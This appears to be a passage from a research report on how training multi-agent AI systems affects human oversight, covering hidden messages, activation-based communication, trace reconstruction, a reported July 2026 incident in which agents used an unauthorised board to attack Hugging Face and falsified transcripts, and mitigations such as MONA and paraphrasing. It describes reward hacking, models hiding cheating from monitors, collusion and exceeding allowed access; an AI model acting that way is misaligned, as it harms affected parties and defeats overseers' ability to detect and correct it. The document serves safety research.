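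None of this evidence shows a hidden code arising in a production system. The 2024 survey notes that relatively simple AI systems have colluded in the real world, but collusion doesn't require a hidden code or even any messages. The survey recommends using realistic but isolated environments to test agents under pressure to collude. Without a measured detection rate from such tests, finding nothing suspicious in a company's traces is weak evidence that its agents are hiding nothing.

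### Exchanging activations instead of words

Developers can also let agents communicate without words. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and one model can pass these directly to another, so the message contains no text for a person to read.

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that natural language is badly suited to communication between agents. An agent produces a message from its internal state, and the receiver has to reconstruct what it needs from the message alone. The paper argues that language can express enough but does not precisely align two models' internal states, so errors accumulate as agents exchange messages.

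A list of activations has far more raw capacity than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, although much of that may be redundant or useless to the receiver.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. Ordinarily, a model turns its final activations into a word, adds the word to its text and continues. An agent in LatentMAS instead feeds the activations back in as its next input, so it reasons without writing. It then passes on its key-value cache, which stores activations for everything it has processed so far. The next agent continues from this cache as though it had done the earlier work itself.

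Zou and colleagues reported up to 14.6% higher accuracy than comparison systems, including teams that exchanged text. Their system wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster. It needed no extra training, so its messages are unreadable because of its design, not because it was optimised for a score. The method requires models with compatible internals and access to their activations, which rules out most teams that mix commercial models.

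According to NewsBreak's *Evaluating AI Research Agents*, a newer system, Jiang and Karniadakis's SwarmEvolve, searches for programs that solve mathematical and scientific problems. It runs ten swarms of 45 agents in each round and keeps the 30 most novel agents in each swarm. Other models, called summarisers, take the activations in those agents' key-value caches as input and write candidate programs. People can read and test the programs, but they can't read what the 300 selected agents passed to the summarisers.

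If the web-shop agents worked this way, an engineer could still review the repaired code, but it would be much harder to find out whether coder A had warned the checker about a risky change. The company would know it had given up readable messages, because somebody has to build the connection between the models. It might not notice a code that developed inside ordinary English. But training a connection between activations end to end could make messages even harder to read than LatentMAS does, because a KL penalty on words can't apply when the agents don't write any.

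### What single models show about teams

Some of the best evidence on how training affects how readable a model's reasoning is comes from models working alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its chain of thought often stated its plan to cheat, and another model that read this reasoning caught the cheating more reliably than one that saw only the actions.

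The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated less at first. With more training, it learned to avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

Penalising only the final output and leaving the reasoning alone isn't fully safe either. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that this could also make a model conceal the corresponding reasoning, and that the concealment carried over to tasks outside the training. One plausible cause is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training a model not to say something in one makes it less likely to say it in the other.

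These findings need some care when applied to teams, because a message such as coder A's report is both the agent's output and part of the whole system's reasoning. Penalising worrying statements in reports therefore resembles Baker and colleagues' penalty on visible bad reasoning, even if the developer thinks of it as ordinary quality control. It could likewise teach coder A to leave out the admission that it only made the tests pass. Not showing the messages to graders would reduce this direct pressure.

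Unlike private reasoning, a message has to make sense to another agent. If the checker is a frozen model from a different company, coder A can't easily hide information in its report in a form the checker can decode. But coder A can leave the shortcut out of its report without the checker's cooperation. Baker and colleagues' result therefore seems to apply more readily to missing information than to hidden messages.

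Reasoning may also be becoming less readable in the models that developers use to build teams of agents. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI was describing one model's reasoning, and many changes in training could make reasoning harder to monitor, so this is not evidence that learning to work with other agents caused the change.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* cites OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to pursue objectives together. He said this was very difficult, partly because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and lost concentration when messages arrived.

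At least some of the messages between OpenAI's agents are still readable. Hundreds of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and people could learn from the record that they had organised themselves into teams and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". The agents used words that people could follow even though their problems were much harder than sharing four numbers. They may also have sent hidden messages, but the readable ones make it unlikely that training with other agents quickly replaces English with a private language.

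## What people can reconstruct from a trained system's records

A reviewer with a complete and readable trace may still not know what happened, which decision caused the result, or why the orchestrator made that decision.

Suppose the web shop's orchestrator sends coder A the instruction "Make sure the discount applies only once." Coder A changes the price function to ignore every code after the first. Coder B stops the page from sending the same code twice. Both report that the shop's own tests pass, and the orchestrator merges the changes without calling the checker. The hidden tests then fail because customers with two different valid codes now get only one discount.

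An engineer could learn what happened from these messages in a few minutes, but the messages don't show which decision caused the failure. The orchestrator worded the instruction badly, coder A misread it, and nobody checked the merged program. To compare these mistakes, the company could rerun the task several times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the repair passes in 1 of 10 reruns with no change, 9 of 10 with a clearer instruction, and 7 of 10 when the orchestrator calls the checker. The clearer instruction adds 80 percentage points and the check adds 60. The gains total more than 100 points because either change could have prevented the same failure, so the failure can't be attributed to a single decision.

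The orchestrator's chain of thought may include a reason for skipping the check, such as "Both changes are small, so I can merge them." But it may not mention what training rewarded, as with Jha and colleagues' silent agents, so the company should compare the stated reason with other runs. If the orchestrator skipped the check in 94% of runs with small changes and 92% of runs with large ones, the size of the change hardly mattered. A more likely explanation is that each step slightly reduced the reward in training and the checker rarely found a fault. The company can't confirm this from the trace of one run. It would need the rewards from training and, ideally, a second orchestrator trained without the penalty for steps.

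### A common format for traces

Zhang proposes a standard format for orchestration traces, with six kinds of event: a decision by the orchestrator, the start of a sub-agent, a message, a tool call, a sub-agent's returned result, and the combining of results. Each event has labels for the agent, its role and the content, and links to the events it depends on. Part of the web-shop run would look like this:

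| No. | Event | Agent | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | Orchestrator | Split the repair between two coders | |
| 2 | Start of sub-agent | Orchestrator | Start coder A | 1 |
| 3 | Message | Orchestrator | "Make sure the discount applies only once" | 2 |
| 4 | Tool call | Coder A | Run the shop's tests | 3 |
| 5 | Returned result | Coder A | "Fixed, and all tests pass" | 4 |
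| 6 | Combining results | Orchestrator | Merge both changes | 5, and coder B's result |
| 7 | Decision | Orchestrator | Stop | 6 |

In an ordinary log sorted by time, coder B's work would be mixed with coder A's. The links let a reviewer work back from the faulty merge to the ambiguous instruction. Zhang has also published a machine-readable schema for the format, an example trace, and a program that checks whether a trace follows the schema.

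A link shows that one event depended on another, but not whether the result would have been different without that other event. As the example of easy and hard bugs showed, people can't use ordinary runs to isolate the effect of starting a sub-agent unless, from the same point, some runs start one and others don't.

The skipped check is also easy to miss in this table, because a call that never took place isn't an event. A reviewer would notice it only if they knew a checker was available. The format doesn't require a list of the options the orchestrator didn't choose. Developers could record those options, the exact version of each model, and the program's state at each decision, so that someone could rerun the decision later.

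### Records from different designs

The Conductor leaves the most readable record because it writes out its whole workflow in advance. A reviewer can check the plan before any work starts, and could stop one that doesn't include a step to verify the answer. Reviewers can also compare plans from different stages of training to see how the Conductor's planning changed, which is how Nielsen and colleagues saw that it had learned to add checks.

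The plan may still not include the reasons for it. In the earlier example about counting stretches of a list, the Conductor's plan assigns both jobs but gives no reason for choosing either model. The Conductor reasons in text before writing the plan, but the reward depends only on format and correctness, so a plan receives the same reward whether its justification is true or false. Nielsen and colleagues also trained the Conductor without a KL penalty, so neither the reward nor any penalty term specifically kept its reasoning close to the original model's.

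Puppeteer, which scores the available agents and picks one at a time, leaves a sequence such as planner, coder, critic, stop. Each agent's instructions are fixed, so a reviewer knows what each choice meant, but the record doesn't include reasons for the choices. If the developer saves the scores, they show how close each decision was. A choice between the critic at 0.48 and stopping at 0.47 could easily have gone the other way, while 0.97 against 0.01 suggests the decision wasn't close. The record is harder to read than the Conductor's, but a reviewer can test what influences a choice by changing one detail of the task and seeing how the scores change.

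The main difficulty with a large swarm is the volume of records. Zhang estimates that most academic experiments have traces of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot's swarms can take thousands. The main agent's log also leaves out most of the work, so a reviewer trying to find the source of a wrong fact needs the sub-agents' logs too, and probably software to search them.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

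*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models can find the source of a failure in a system's logs. It introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that were prompted rather than trained on a score. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The paper reports that these errors were often subtle and took considerable effort to locate.

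"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The gap between the scores still suggests that the step is harder to identify than the agent, since a log may have a hundred steps while a team has only a few agents.

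Mistakes are hard to find in long logs because the judge must make many correct judgements in a row. Repeatedly halving a log of 128 steps to isolate one step takes seven judgements. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Checking step by step can require many more judgements. To find a mistake at step 60, the judge has to clear 59 good steps and then recognise the bad one. Even at 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

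A correct label can also omit important information. In the web-shop run, a judge might correctly name coder A's change as the decisive error, since correcting it would have saved the repair. But the label would leave out the skipped check, which may be the habit most worth correcting. The benchmark also uses only runs already known to have failed, so it doesn't test whether a judge would notice a repair that passed its tests by cheating.

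### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led to a much larger reconstruction. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company never intended to release the research model.

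*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. No developer had appointed an orchestrator, but one agent took on much of that role and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. The case shows how well people can reconstruct what many agents did, but it doesn't test a trained orchestrator.

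The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

The investigators first had about 80 transcripts, and later about 285. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages, estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that the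 final transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. The investigators estimated these times from points where an agent received the current time, for example in a web server's reply. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

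The messages used English words but were heavily abbreviated. One request for help ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that nothing in the program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators sometimes misread them. For example, they first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

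**False records.** Some agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some recorded tool calls don't match what ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, so some doubt remains about what happened.

Nobody could read this much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One reported a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear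 that the attacking agent's harmless-sounding description of it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

The chains of thought still revealed the mistaken belief about the scorer, which explains why agents kept looking for ways to cheat after working out how to produce the expected answers. The analysis agents also classified the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. But the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's stated motive may not be what caused its actions.

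The causes of the attack's growth are harder to identify. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The timing strongly suggests that this news led the others to join. Researchers could have tested this by giving copies of the agents the same history without the news, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model, even for its own researchers.

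The investigators also don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on July 12. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, so nobody knows whether the agents would have fooled the scorer.

### Did training cause the coordination?

Wijk and colleagues do not attribute the coordination to training. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training. One researcher they interviewed said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but the investigators didn't examine whether it does.

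According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said in a presentation that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Knowing that a behaviour appeared during training helps narrow the search for its cause, but it doesn't show which reward, if any, produced it.

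METR had proposed that investigations of such incidents also cover this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. A full investigation would need records of both training and the incident, and METR acknowledged that it could take weeks or months.

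### What developers disclose about training

Outsiders often don't know whether anyone trained a system's coordination. In Zhang's survey of public information up to 4 May 2026, only Moonshot says it trains its orchestrator, but it has not published enough about the data and training procedure for others to reproduce the result.

The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how the products work. OpenAI presents Codex as a command centre for software agents working in parallel. Claude Code comes with sub-agents for exploring and planning, and users can define their own. Anthropic has also described a project in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. None of these documents states whether coordination was a training target, and the omission isn't evidence either way.

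Two other statements concern OpenAI's models, though not Codex specifically: the researcher's remark to Wijk and colleagues, and Noam Brown's comment, mentioned earlier, about training models alongside other agents. Neither specifies the reward or whether OpenAI trains a separate orchestrator. Wijk and colleagues' report also omits some details of how the main model was trained, which OpenAI removed, citing intellectual property.

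This limits what customers can learn from their own records. If the web shop bought its orchestrator from another company, it could save every message and rerun failed repairs to see which decisions mattered. It could also show that the orchestrator skips the checker regardless of the size of the change. But it couldn't tell whether the orchestrator learned to do this from a penalty on steps unless the seller disclosed how it trained the model.

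## Training methods that keep coordination under human control

A company that trains its own orchestrator can guard against skipped checks in advance, rather than work out afterwards why they happen. The program around the agents can refuse to merge any change that the checker hasn't reported on, and training can't remove that rule. But the orchestrator still writes the checker's instructions, and training can change how it writes them. If each step reduces its reward, the orchestrator may learn to ask for a quick check, such as confirming that the files exist.

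### Fixed agents, roles and message forms

The most common limit of this kind is to freeze the sub-agents. A frozen coder can't learn to idle or to communicate with the orchestrator in a private code, and earlier tests of that coder remain valid. But the orchestrator can still learn to prefer a coder that already cheats. In Wu and colleagues' BrowseComp experiment, freezing the sub-agents sacrificed little performance, since training them too gained about three points at best.

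Developers can also fix each agent's role and train the system only to choose which agent acts next. Puppeteer works this way and still improved with training. But this design can't learn better instructions, an ability that Nielsen and colleagues thought explained part of their larger Conductor's advantage.

A message form limits what agents can tell each other. Suppose every job description in the web shop must name one of 20 files, one of 10 kinds of fault and one of 8 desired behaviours, and the surrounding program rejects anything else. This allows 1,600 possible messages, so each carries at most about 10.6 bits, which leaves little room for hidden content. The orchestrator could still use an allowed term to mean something else, such as naming the page when it wants a change to the price function.

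Restricting messages to a form also removes useful information. If there is no field for side effects, coder A can't warn that its change will affect refunds. A free-text field would allow the warning but would also reopen the channel. One compromise is to show that field to engineers and hide it from the other agents. Messages that follow a form can also still be false. In Jha and colleagues' exit-finding teams, a human-written template produced the false claim to have checked every onward door.

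### Searching only among valid workflows

*MermaidFlow* (2025) restricts workflow search to structures that a program can check. It represents each workflow as a diagram in Mermaid, a text language for flow charts. Each box has a type that determines its inputs and outputs. The search adds, deletes or replaces boxes, redraws arrows, or combines two earlier workflows. A checker rejects diagrams with mismatched types, invalid roles or disconnected parts. In each round, a language model proposes four candidates and picks the most promising one, which the system then runs on validation problems.

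The MermaidFlow paper calls its method "safety-constrained", meaning that the workflows are well formed and can run, not that they behave harmlessly. The method addresses broken code. It produced working programs more than 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for AFlow, which edits Python directly. The guarantee covers only the workflow diagram, because a language model translates the diagram into Python after the check.

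MermaidFlow's rules can permit harmful changes. They let the search delete a box if the box before it produces the type of input that the box after it needs. The search could therefore remove a security reviewer that receives code and passes on code. The workflow that lost most of its refusals in Shao and colleagues' AFlow experiment would probably also satisfy the rules, since it only wrote several answers and chose among them, and MermaidFlow has a box type for that.

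Developers can add their own rules, such as requiring every path to the output to go through a security reviewer. This would guarantee that the reviewer runs, but not that it catches problems. The restriction itself does not seem to hurt performance much. MermaidFlow averaged 80.75% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 78.67% for AFlow.

### Rewarding each step by itself

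The methods so far limit what training can change. Process supervision, which Ought argued for, instead changes the reward. A human or model overseer grades each step, and training uses those grades.

Developers often combine such grades with a reward for the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that this still permits reward hacking over several steps, because early steps still earn credit for later results. Training therefore favours behaviour that looks good to the overseer and raises the final score, by whatever means.

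Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, stops later rewards from flowing back. In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the reward that counts towards step i is

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

where T is the last step. In MONA it is only

r_i + a_i

Here r_i is the immediate reward and a_i is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The training program splits each attempt into single steps and updates the model on each one separately. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

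Suppose the web shop's orchestrator assigns each bug to a coder, then decides whether to merge the repair. The hidden tests run after the merge. As in the earlier example, coder A passes on 50% of bugs with honest repairs, and coder B passes on 90%, mostly by cheating on the tests. An engineer who doesn't know about the cheating reviews the delegation before either coder starts and rates both A and B 0.7.

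| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's approval | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average test score later | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward for delegating, with approval plus outcome | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Reward for delegating, with MONA | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the reward is approval plus outcome, the orchestrator learns to choose coder B. Giving approval more weight wouldn't help, because both choices get the same approval. With MONA, training favours neither coder, even though nobody has detected the cheating. To send more work to coder A, the company would still need an engineer who knows that A is better.

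The table also shows a drawback of MONA, which is that coder B's higher success rate would not affect training even if all of B's passes were honest. The engineer could study both coders separately and approve of the better one. But if she judged them by their pass rates on the hidden tests, she would bring back the preference for the cheating coder.

### What the MONA experiments found

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to handle invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other −1, so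 an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, writing more critically about an English applicant than about a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its reward dropped sharply. The MONA agent, with the same monitor and rewards, scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

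This evidence is relevant to teams of agents because the summary works like a message from one agent to another, although one model played both roles. The monitor's penalty did not cause the hiding, since the agent still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They think the model did this because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

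Another experiment tested the objection to combining step grades with outcomes. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A grader checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. After ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. All ten tests were valid, so a larger reward for valid tests wouldn't have discouraged this. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality ones.

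The clearest cheating rates come from a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two. Heath (2026) calculated them in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the original experiment's published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

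That agent had an ideal overseer, whose approval the researchers derived from a policy that already did the task properly. When Heath used a learned overseer, the best agent still never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training. The learned overseer also included a model trained to predict cheating, and MONA is supposed to work without that information.

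### Where MONA stops working

Approval has to come from the overseer's judgement, not from later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. Cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model.

This conflicts with some of the best methods for credit assignment. C3 and E³-ORCH return to a decision, try alternatives and score each by what follows. In the web shop, they would measure coder B's higher pass rate more accurately and reinforce choosing it more reliably. They solve the problem of noisy credit, but they also make the orchestrator better at finding whatever raises the score, including cheats.

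MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a coder writing the expected answers into its program. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This is hard to do in a swarm, where one orchestrator decision may start dozens of sub-agents.

There is also no good evidence yet from teams of separately rewarded agents. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including hiding their limits in their opening bids, but settled on competitive bidding under both methods.

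*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* predicts that the method will become a major handicap for advanced systems, though it may be little or no handicap today. One reason is that an engineer judging the fortieth step of a repair may need to know what the agent learned in the first 39, and checking that could take as much work as redoing the repair. Farquhar and colleagues also expect some loss of performance, because an overseer won't approve a good move that it doesn't understand. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake.

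The MONA paper didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm it considered limited. It also describes a compromise in which each action is credited with rewards from the next few steps but not from later ones. In the grid world, allowing more steps generally improved performance but also led to more cheating.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

A developer can also hide the agents' chains of thought from graders and leave the rest of the training loop unchanged. This is meant to avoid the result that Baker and colleagues found, in which a model penalised for its reasoning kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

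OpenAI adopted this as policy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines it published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and they apply only to reinforcement learning.

The policy is easy to break by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

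Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees but explains how damage could go unnoticed. Suppose a model mentions dangerous goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives only those attempts a lower score. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The review also reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

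A grader that cannot see the reasoning will give full marks to some cheats that it could otherwise have caught. Developers can catch some of these with a separate monitor that reads everything but does not affect the reward. When the monitor finds a cheat, engineers can stop the run and repair the test. But if they train several orchestrators and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they are again selecting for reasoning that looks innocent.

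Messages between agents are harder to protect because some of the better training methods, such as LEAD-RL, depend on grading them. Grading only the final answer would remove the direct reward for making reports look good, but the company's agents would again share credit for the result. The earlier work on single models also found that rewarding outputs alone can still change the reasoning.

### Rewriting messages between agents

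In paraphrasing, another model rewrites each message between agents before the receiver sees it, which disrupts any code that depends on exact wording. If coder A hides information in how it phrases a report, the paraphraser replaces that phrasing with its own. Paraphrasing during training also reduces the reward agents get from using such a code.

Paraphrasing gives only partial protection, since some of the hidden messages in Mathew and colleagues' experiments survived it. The tone of the loan summaries might survive too, because a faithful paraphrase of a critical summary is still critical. A partly effective paraphraser can also fail when agents send many messages. For example, a receiver might read a hidden yes-or-no signal correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the sender repeats the signal in 25 messages and the receiver goes by the majority, it will be right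 about 85% of the time.

The paraphraser can also introduce errors. If it does so in 2% of messages, a repair that depends on seven messages has a 13% chance of being affected by at least one error. File names, prices and code must stay exactly as they are, so the company would have to exempt them, and agents could then hide information in them. Paraphrasing also requires an extra model call for each message.

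### Tests that stay out of training

Strict tests that never affect the reward can show whether a rising score reflects real improvement. In the web shop, coder B passes the training tests on 90% of bugs but would pass a good separate test on only 10%. A growing gap between the two scores suggests reward hacking, although it can also mean that the system hasn't learned to handle new bugs. Hu and colleagues used a strict evaluator in this way to confirm cheats, and the MONA test-writing experiment also depended on one.

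The tests lose value if developers keep using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 workflows each repair 60% of bugs, and the company tries each on 50 bugs. The standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, although it is no better than the others. The company therefore needs another set of bugs that it uses only once, after choosing a version, which means it can't train on those bugs or learn from them earlier.

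Held-out tests of ability don't reveal a loss of safety, as the AFlow experiment showed. Detecting one requires separate safety tests after each change to the orchestration, even if no model has changed. Testing with Shao and colleagues' 160 malicious requests takes 160 runs for the final workflow alone, or 3,200 for the workflows from all 20 search rounds. Such a test would easily have caught the fall in refusals, but rare failures are harder to find. The company needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

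If a search is allowed to keep only workflows that pass the safety tests, it is partly optimising for passing those tests. It could then find a workflow that refuses the 160 known test requests but accepts similar ones. Testing workflows on new requests reduces this risk.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An orchestrator can change between these reviews, for instance when a customer adds a sub-agent or a router updates itself from user feedback, so whoever runs the system would need to repeat the tests too.

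### The competitive case

How much performance would a company give up by keeping its designed system? A fair answer needs designed, partly trained and fully trained systems that use the same models and the same total computation. The *MermaidFlow* paper comes part of the way, because every system in its comparison used GPT-4o-mini. These are the average scores on its four benchmarks:

| Type of system | Number tested | Range of average scores |
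|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4 | 72.9–74.4% |
| Team designed by hand | 4 | 70.8–76.6% |
| Team arranged with a trained component | 2 | 75.9–79.4% |
| Team arranged by a language model, including by search | 4 | 73.2–80.8% |

The best searched workflow beat the best hand-designed team by about 4 points, but some automatically arranged teams did worse than hand-designed ones. The comparison doesn't include a fully trained team, because no system in it changed GPT-4o-mini's weights. It also doesn't equalise computation. MermaidFlow and AFlow both ran for 20 rounds but may have made different numbers of model calls. Computation or training length also differs between the systems in Ke and colleagues' comparison of AFlow with a trained orchestrator, and in Wu and colleagues' comparison of partly and fully trained teams.

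A proper comparison would also have to count the resources used in training. Training the Conductor took roughly 150,000 calls to its workers, and the finished system makes about three calls per problem. If a designed team needed five calls to do equally well, the trained system would save two calls per problem and make up for its training calls after about 75,000 problems. A company with millions of users would reach that number quickly, but a small web shop might never reach it.

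Developers have other reasons to train on outcomes. Orchestrator-8B did better than the same model without training, at a third of the cost. Scoring by test results also takes much less time than human approval. At two minutes per plan, an engineer would need 1,700 hours to approve the 51,000 plans in the Conductor's training. A model could approve plans faster, but the orchestrator might learn to fool that model. Outcome rewards can also teach a system good strategies that no overseer would have thought to approve.

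But some of the measured advantage may not be real. In the test-writing experiment, the ordinarily trained agent scored higher on its own reward but wrote worse programs. A company that compared the two agents on that reward would choose the wrong one and wrongly conclude that the safer method, MONA, had made the agent perform worse.

Developers sometimes accept slower progress in return for more confidence. OpenAI says the requirements it introduced after the Hugging Face incident slow its releases. For a company like the web shop, the case for restrictions is strongest where a wrong repair is expensive and the tests are known to miss errors, because a higher score is then least likely to mean better work.
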